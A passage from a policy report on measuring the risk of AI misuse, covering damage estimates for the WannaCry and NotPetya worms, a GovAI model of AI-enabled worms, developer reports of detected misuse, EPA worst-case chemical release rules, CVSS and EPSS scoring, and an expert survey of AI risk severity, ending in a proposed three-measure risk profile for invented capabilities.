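Losses from cyberattacks also vary enormously. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, estimated in 2016 that a typical incident cost the affected company less than $200,000. The most damaging attacks on record are probably two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another by itself, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one.

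In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that WannaCry caused between $1bn and $4bn in damage and NotPetya about $10bn. The NotPetya figure is some 50,000 times Romanosky's typical loss, though it adds up the damage to many victims. Among the other large incidents reviewed by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the costliest were the data thefts from the US Office of Personnel Management, at $760m, and the health insurer Anthem, at $376m.

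These figures are much less certain than a count of deaths. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a study that added $1.8bn in direct losses at eight companies to $7.3bn in lost revenue among the businesses that depended on them. Including victims the study left out would raise the total to about $17bn, while a calculation from a Ukrainian minister's statement gives only $2.6bn. Estimates for older worms are even less certain. Those presented at a congressional hearing in 2003 for the cost of one worm, SoBig, ranged from $500m to $30bn. A Pareto curve fitted to such numbers could have almost any exponent, depending on the estimates chosen.

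The two worms also show how suddenly an average can change. From 2009 to 2016, no worm that destroyed data caused as much as $1bn in damage, so the yearly average from worms that damaging was zero. If WannaCry cost $1bn, the average from 2009 to 2025 was about $0.65bn a year, and NotPetya accounted for more than 90% of it.

Cybercrime as a whole has a different pattern. If it costs about $500bn a year, the estimate Anterola and colleagues use, NotPetya's damage equalled about 2% of one year's losses. Rare, very large attacks have therefore not caused most of the harm from cybercrime. Even a worm that did $150bn in damage would have to strike more than three times a year to match the losses from all other cybercrime. But the estimate of total losses is shaky, and at the low end of its range, $100bn a year, one such worm would cost more than a year of all other cybercrime.

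The WannaCry and NotPetya worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry contained a switch that stopped most of the damage after a security researcher found it about seven hours into the attack. NotPetya targeted Ukraine, but it still did severe damage in other countries. A list of past losses leaves out near misses like these, so it may understate how bad the worst attacks can be.

Halstead and Righetti tried several ways of estimating how much damage a worst-case version of WannaCry would have done in 2017. In the simplest, the worm has no kill switch, computers have no protective update, and infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours. Two extra hours of spread raise the damage from $2bn to $6bn, and twelve extra hours raise it to $2.2tn. They think the higher figures are unrealistic because companies would disconnect their computers, the worm would run out of new ones to infect, and a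 company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail. Scenarios by the insurance market Lloyd's, which try to account for limits on a worm's spread, put the damage between $85bn and $193bn. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $100bn.

Even this lower figure is about ten times NotPetya's actual damage and 500,000 times the typical incident. It is a hundred times the $1bn in California's law, a threshold that both real worms may have reached. But it is less than the hundreds of billions that OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires.

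### GovAI's model of AI-enabled worms

Halstead and Righetti published their report in July 2026 to estimate how much AI could add to this danger. They focus on what they call elite exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to take control of a computer without its user doing anything, and that work on more than ten million machines. Very few people can write them. The attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya didn't have to write their own, because someone had leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed.

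The model divides potential attackers into five groups, from about a million hobbyists to around five leading states. For each group, it combines estimates of how many could launch a destructive worm, how willing they would be to launch it, and how much damage it would cause. It then compares a world in which AI stops improving with one in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write an elite exploit within three months. The second case assumes that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards.

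Halstead and Righetti ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute to estimate each group's capability and willingness. Only 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters took part in each round. Their answers, when entered into the model, imply that AI would add roughly $1bn to $10bn a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

The participants also estimated the overall risk directly. The median expert thought AI of this kind would raise the chance of a worm causing at least $10bn in damage during 2026 to 41%, about 3.5 times the chance without it. The median superforecaster said 15%, about three times the chance without it. Their estimates of the total yearly damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These totals are much higher than the model's figure, partly because the model stops at the first major attack.

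The survey gives less evidence about the size of the worst attack than these figures suggest. Halstead and Righetti chose the range of damage from a worm, $1bn to $150bn, themselves rather than asking participants to estimate it. The experts' answers therefore help to estimate how often a worm might strike, but the upper limit on damage is Halstead and Righetti's own judgement. The model would exclude a worm that could do $1tn in damage, however likely it was.

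Participants had also read a draft of the report, which may have influenced their estimates, but they disagreed sharply about which attackers posed the greatest danger. Some thought less skilled attackers were more likely to do enormous damage by accident, because they would target their worms badly. This weakens the argument that criminals will avoid disasters that bring them no profit, since an attacker who releases a worm may not be able to control how far it spreads.

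AI has since improved faster than the participants expected. Their median forecasts for when AI would give hackers this much help ranged from 2029 to 2032, but Halstead and Righetti now think it is hard to rule out that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would already do so if it were freely available without safeguards. They base this mainly on Anthropic's own tests. Experts with large computing budgets used the model in those tests, so the results don't show what a lone hacker could achieve.

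On these figures, worms would still add less expected harm than the $67.9bn a year that Anterola and colleagues estimate for AI-assisted cybercrime, most of it from common attacks. The comparison is rough, because the two calculations make different assumptions about access and attackers and both rest largely on judgement. But it suggests that worms would rank first if severity were graded by the worst case, and that deceptive emails might if it were graded by expected harm.

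### Detected misuse of AI

AI developers' published accounts of the misuse they have discovered are the most direct evidence of what attackers do with AI. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November, it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. OpenAI's reports that year mostly described people using its models to do familiar things faster.

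If each of the 17 organisations in the extortion case had paid $500,000, the criminal would have received $8.5m, less than 1% of the threshold in California's law. The total loss would be larger than the ransoms, because victims also have to repair their systems and may lose customers. The harm from spying is even harder to price.

These cases can't establish what typical misuse looks like, because developers usually choose to publish cases that are new or serious. The typical case is probably less serious. The worst cases may also be missing, because developers can't monitor people who run downloaded models on their own computers, and skilled attackers try not to be noticed. Closing an attacker's account may also prevent the most harmful part of an attack, in which case the recorded harm is less than the attack would otherwise have caused.

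Even a complete record would probably be too short to include the extremes. If one in 1,000 cases of serious misuse led to a disaster, a developer who had investigated 300 cases would have a 74% chance of having seen no disasters. The older records are longer, but the terrorism data end in 2007 and the two worms date from 2017, so neither includes anyone who used a modern AI model.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, used evidence from AI-assisted plots to judge how AI might change terrorism. They judge it "likely or probable" that help with planning will increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. They call an increase in severity only a "realistic possibility", because attackers still have to overcome practical obstacles. These two ratings are closer than they sound, since on the scale British intelligence analysts use, "likely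 or probable" means a chance of roughly 55% to 75% and "realistic possibility" means 40% to 50%. They also stress that these judgements are about the direction of change, not its size.

If the sizes of attacks have a heavy tail, an increase in their number can make a disaster more likely even when no individual attack is more dangerous. Clauset and Woodard illustrated this with forecasts for 2012 to 2021. With 400 deadly attacks a year, they put the chance of at least one as large as the New York attack at 4% to 12% over the decade. With 2,000 a year, they put it at 19% to 46%.

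This applies to AI only if the additional attackers are about as capable as the existing ones. If AI mainly attracts amateurs whose attacks rarely kill more than a few people, the number of attacks could double with little change in the risk of a disaster. The trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage in laboratory work is some evidence for this view, but it tested models from mid-2025. If AI mostly helped people already skilled enough to attempt a large attack, the risk would rise faster than the number of attacks.

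## Using different reference points for different decisions

Two rankings can both be useful even if one puts computer worms above deceptive emails and the other puts them below, because people use rankings to make different decisions. A company deciding whether to restrict a model faces a different problem from a police force deciding where to send its staff. Aven and colleagues hold that the right measure depends on the situation. If so, much of the dispute over reference points should ease once people name the decision they have to make. This approach works fairly well for decisions about safeguards, spending, emergency response and public information, but no reference point is enough by itself for any of the four.

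### When to require safeguards

Safeguards have to be in place before an attack, often before anyone knows how many people will attempt one, so it makes sense to start with the worst credible harm. This can also save work, because if even the worst credible misuse would do little damage and few people would attempt it, nobody has to estimate its probability.

American chemical safety law works in a similar way. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. Each site has to calculate how far a toxic cloud, fire or explosion could seriously injure people in a worst-case release. All but the lowest-risk processes also need an alternative release, which has to be more likely. EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999), a guide for chemical distributors, gives the assumptions:

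| | Worst-case release | Alternative release |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Everything in the largest tank or pipe; a toxic gas escapes within 10 minutes | Depends on the accident chosen |
| Weather | Wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, so gas disperses slowly | Wind of 3 metres per second and less stable air, or the site's typical weather |
| Safety equipment | Only passive protection, such as a wall around the tank | Automatic valves and sprays can count too |
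| Likelihood | The site may not take it into account | Higher than for the worst case |

For example, if a rural site released 20,000 pounds of sulphur dioxide, the dangerous cloud would reach about 11 miles. In a city it would reach 4.5 miles, because buildings stir the air and dilute the gas.

This worst case is a convention. A site doesn't have to explain what would make the tank fail, and EPA accepts that someone might think of a larger release. Like the nuclear regulators' 1962 rule, the method makes sites comparable without proving that nothing worse could happen.

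The result helps determine a site's legal duties. Under eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, the government's online text of the rule, a process qualifies for the lightest of three programmes if its worst-case release would not reach any place where members of the public could be exposed, it has caused no deaths, injuries or environmental clean-up off the site in the past five years, and the operator has coordinated its emergency procedures with local responders. Other processes need a fuller prevention programme.

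The worst-case calculation can reward the wrong precautions. A site gets no credit for an automatic shut-off valve, but splitting its 20,000 pounds of sulphur dioxide between two tanks cuts the distance in EPA's formula from 11 miles to 7.7. This helps if only one tank fails, but an earthquake could break both. An AI capability grade that ignores safeguards has a similar drawback, since a developer can't improve the grade by building better safeguards.

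A worst-case trigger would also miss Capability A, the invented payment fraud, because no single fraud costs more than $5m. Under the chemical rule, a process that has recently injured someone off the site can't use the lightest programme, however small its worst case. An AI regulator could likewise require safeguards when a capability has a record of causing harm, even if each incident is modest.

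The chemical rule may soon change. In 2024, EPA restored many requirements that it had adopted in 2017 and mostly withdrawn in 2019. Sites have until May 2027 to meet several of them, including third-party audits, and until May 2028 to update their risk management plans. But EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) would reduce what the agency considers unnecessary burdens. The law firm Spencer Fane expects a final rule later this year, according to its August note, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The proposal targets the 2024 amendments, whereas the two release scenarios date from the 1990s.

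### How to rank spending

Expected harm is the best starting point for a budget because it puts common crimes and rare disasters on one scale. But the budget should depend on how much expected harm the money would prevent. Suppose $10m a year could either stop 5% of Capability A's frauds or halve the risk from Capability B, the invented attack on banking networks. The first option would prevent $22m of harm a year and the second $25m, so B would be the slightly better investment even though A causes almost nine times as much expected harm.

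In software security, severity alone can be a poor guide to which flaws to fix first because it leaves out how likely attackers are to exploit them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10, and its base score assumes the reasonable worst-case impact across the different settings where people might use the software. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains both systems and warns that the CVSS base score measures severity, not risk.

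Attackers use only a small minority of known flaws. FIRST cites research that puts the share ever seen in real attacks at 2% to 7%. In a comparison from October 2023, it found attacks that month on 3,852 of about 139,000 flaws, or 2.8%. These were the results of two ways of choosing which flaws to fix:

| Flaws to fix | Share of all flaws | Share of exploited flaws fixed | Share of repairs that fixed an exploited flaw |
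|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63% | 65% |

A company that relied on CVSS would have made about 21 times as many repairs, and 96% of them would have fixed flaws that nobody was seen exploiting that month. These figures are three years old, and AI models have since become much better at writing exploits, so attackers may now exploit a larger share of flaws.

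EPSS has the opposite weakness, because its score doesn't show whether a flaw would expose harmless information or stop a hospital's computers. The company in the second row would also have missed more than a third of the exploited flaws. It can't multiply the two scores to get expected harm, because a CVSS score of 10 doesn't mean twice as much damage as a score of 5, and neither score measures the damage to a particular company.

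Ranking by expected harm avoids that problem only if the estimates are good enough. If the chance of B's $50bn loss were one in 5,000 instead of one in 1,000, halving the risk would prevent only about $5m a year in expected losses, and the money would be better spent on A. A government may still want to reserve part of its budget for catastrophes whose probability it can't estimate well.

### How to plan a response

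Emergency responders need to know what they will have to do, and they can't learn that from an average. A small attack on one bank requires different preparations from a failure of the whole payment network, and B's expected loss of $50m doesn't describe either event.

For routine crime, the typical case is a good guide. Capability A produces about 400 successful frauds a year, so banks can estimate how many investigators they need. The worst credible case is more useful for finding what would be missing in a disaster. Planning for the $50bn attack might show that employers couldn't pay wages while the banking networks were down.

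The alternative release in the chemical rule falls between these two. According to EPA, the operator must choose an accident that would be dangerous beyond the site, if one is possible, and consider its accident history and the failures identified in its safety reviews. A fire service can use the result to plan for an accident it might plausibly face, while the worst-case release shows how far an evacuation might have to extend.

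Two scenarios can still leave out cases that fall between them, which is why the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a wider range of scenarios. Planners for AI misuse should choose scenarios that differ in the response they require, not just in their death tolls. A developer may be able to stop a fraudster by closing an account, but that won't stop a worm that has already been released.

### What to tell the public

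People deciding how to protect themselves need to know what usually happens, how bad it could get and how likely that is. Telling customers that payment fraud typically costs its victims $1m, or that banks could suffer a $50bn attack, gives them only part of that information. An expected loss of $50m a year is even less helpful, because most people would mistake it for a forecast.

The chemical rule gives the public distances without probabilities. Someone who lives eight miles from the rural sulphur dioxide tank can learn that they are within reach of the worst-case release, but not whether to expect it once in a century or once in a million years. The alternative release doesn't help with this, since the rule only requires it to be more likely than the worst case. A frightened resident may make the same mistake as readers of the 1957 nuclear report, who remembered the death toll but forgot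 how unlikely the accident was.

Publishing a probability helps, though Sunstein's evidence suggests that many people will still neglect it. B's probability may be easier to understand as one chance in 50 over 20 years than as one in 1,000 each year. Officials could also say what they would advise people to do in the usual case and in the worst one, so that the difference between the two matters even to people who ignore the numbers.

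### Probabilities across five levels of severity

Experts don't have to choose between reference points if an assessor asks how likely each level of harm is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries this question. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

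The experts considered 24 AI risks, but estimated severity only for those they knew about. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100bn in losses. They made one set of estimates assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and another assuming that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

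Without new measures, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to deliberate misuse, was 21%. With practical measures, it fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

A single grade leaves out information that the full answers contain. On a scale from 1 to 5, weapons and cyberattacks had almost the same average severity as false information (3.49 and 3.44), but the estimated chance of catastrophe was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.8% for false information. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this difference may not be real, but two harms can have the same average severity and different chances of catastrophe. For example, an even split between levels 3 and 4 gives an average of 3.5, and so does a 75% chance of level 3 with a 25% chance of level 5, but only the second includes any chance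 of catastrophe.

The percentages may be unreliable. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though under a much stricter definition that required at least 800 million deaths instead of one million. The surveyed experts also disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, the figure that matters most for worst-case grading.

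The scale itself has a gap between its "severe" level, which ends at $10bn, and its "catastrophic" level, which starts at $100bn, so B's $50bn loss belongs to neither. The researchers had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10bn partly because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. This suggests that losses from many incidents could count together. If so, the $67.9bn a year that Anterola and colleagues estimate for AI-assisted cybercrime would pass $100bn in less than two years, without any single disaster. Some of the 21% may therefore represent ordinary crime on a very large scale.

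### A short profile of Capabilities A and B

Distributing 100 points is a good way to question experts, but officials may want something shorter. A profile could give them three measures for each capability:

| | Capability A: payment fraud | Capability B: attacks on banking networks |
|---|---|---|
| Typical harm | $1m per successful attempt; 60% of attempts fail | $0.5m per successful attempt; 98.9% of attempts fail |
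| Worst credible harm | $5m from one fraud; almost certain to happen each year | $50bn from one attack; 0.1% chance each year |
| Expected harm per year | $440m | About $50m |

Read together, the figures make clear that A causes steady harm and B causes a rare disaster, which no single figure shows. The probability listed beside the worst case matters most, because without it readers can't tell why B's expected harm is lower than A's.

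The figures should also have ranges. If analysts can only say that the yearly chance of the $50bn loss is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, B's expected harm is from $5m to $500m, and they don't know whether that is above or below A's. A single figure of $50m would hide this uncertainty.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed version of the same idea. Assessors trace how an AI system could cause harm, then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as ones that each span a factor of ten. They record their evidence and assumptions, and software combines the results into a report card. Broad bands suit AI misuse because analysts can often justify an estimate of "between one in 1,000 and one in 100" when they couldn't justify a precise figure like 0.4%.

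### Objections to the profile

A profile takes more work than a grade. British planners said they lacked the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios, and an AI company might have to assess dozens of capabilities each time it released a model. Chemical distributors manage two scenarios partly because EPA gives them standard equations and free software, but nobody has an equation that turns a model's test score into a number of victims. A company could save effort by first checking quickly whether each capability could cause one very large loss or many smaller ones, and preparing full profiles only for those that could.

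Reporting several figures also gives people more chances to choose a convenient one. A company that sells a model with Capability B could truthfully say that a typical successful attack costs only half as much as a typical fraud. EPA limits this problem for the worst case by prescribing most of the assumptions, but it lets the site choose many of those for the alternative release, so the site has some freedom to pick a mild accident. An AI regulator could prescribe the attacker's skill, budget and time, and require companies to publish all three measures together. It should also decide in advance which measure to use for each decision, because a company that has already seen the results will be tempted to pick the one that lets it release the model.

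The hardest objection is that some decisions need a single trigger. A company either releases a model or doesn't, and three figures may support different choices. But a trigger can use more than one measure, as the lightest programme in the chemical rule does. For example, a regulator could require safeguards if a single attack could cost more than $1bn and has at least a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of happening, or if expected harm exceeds $100m a year. B would meet the first condition and A the second.

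Both limits are arbitrary, and because cybercrime already costs so much, nearly every widely used model might exceed the second. That would be a serious problem if the company couldn't release a model that exceeded it, but the two limits don't have to lead to the same safeguards. The company could restrict a model that exceeds the first to vetted users, and release one that exceeds only the second with fraud monitoring and a fast way for banks to report abuse.
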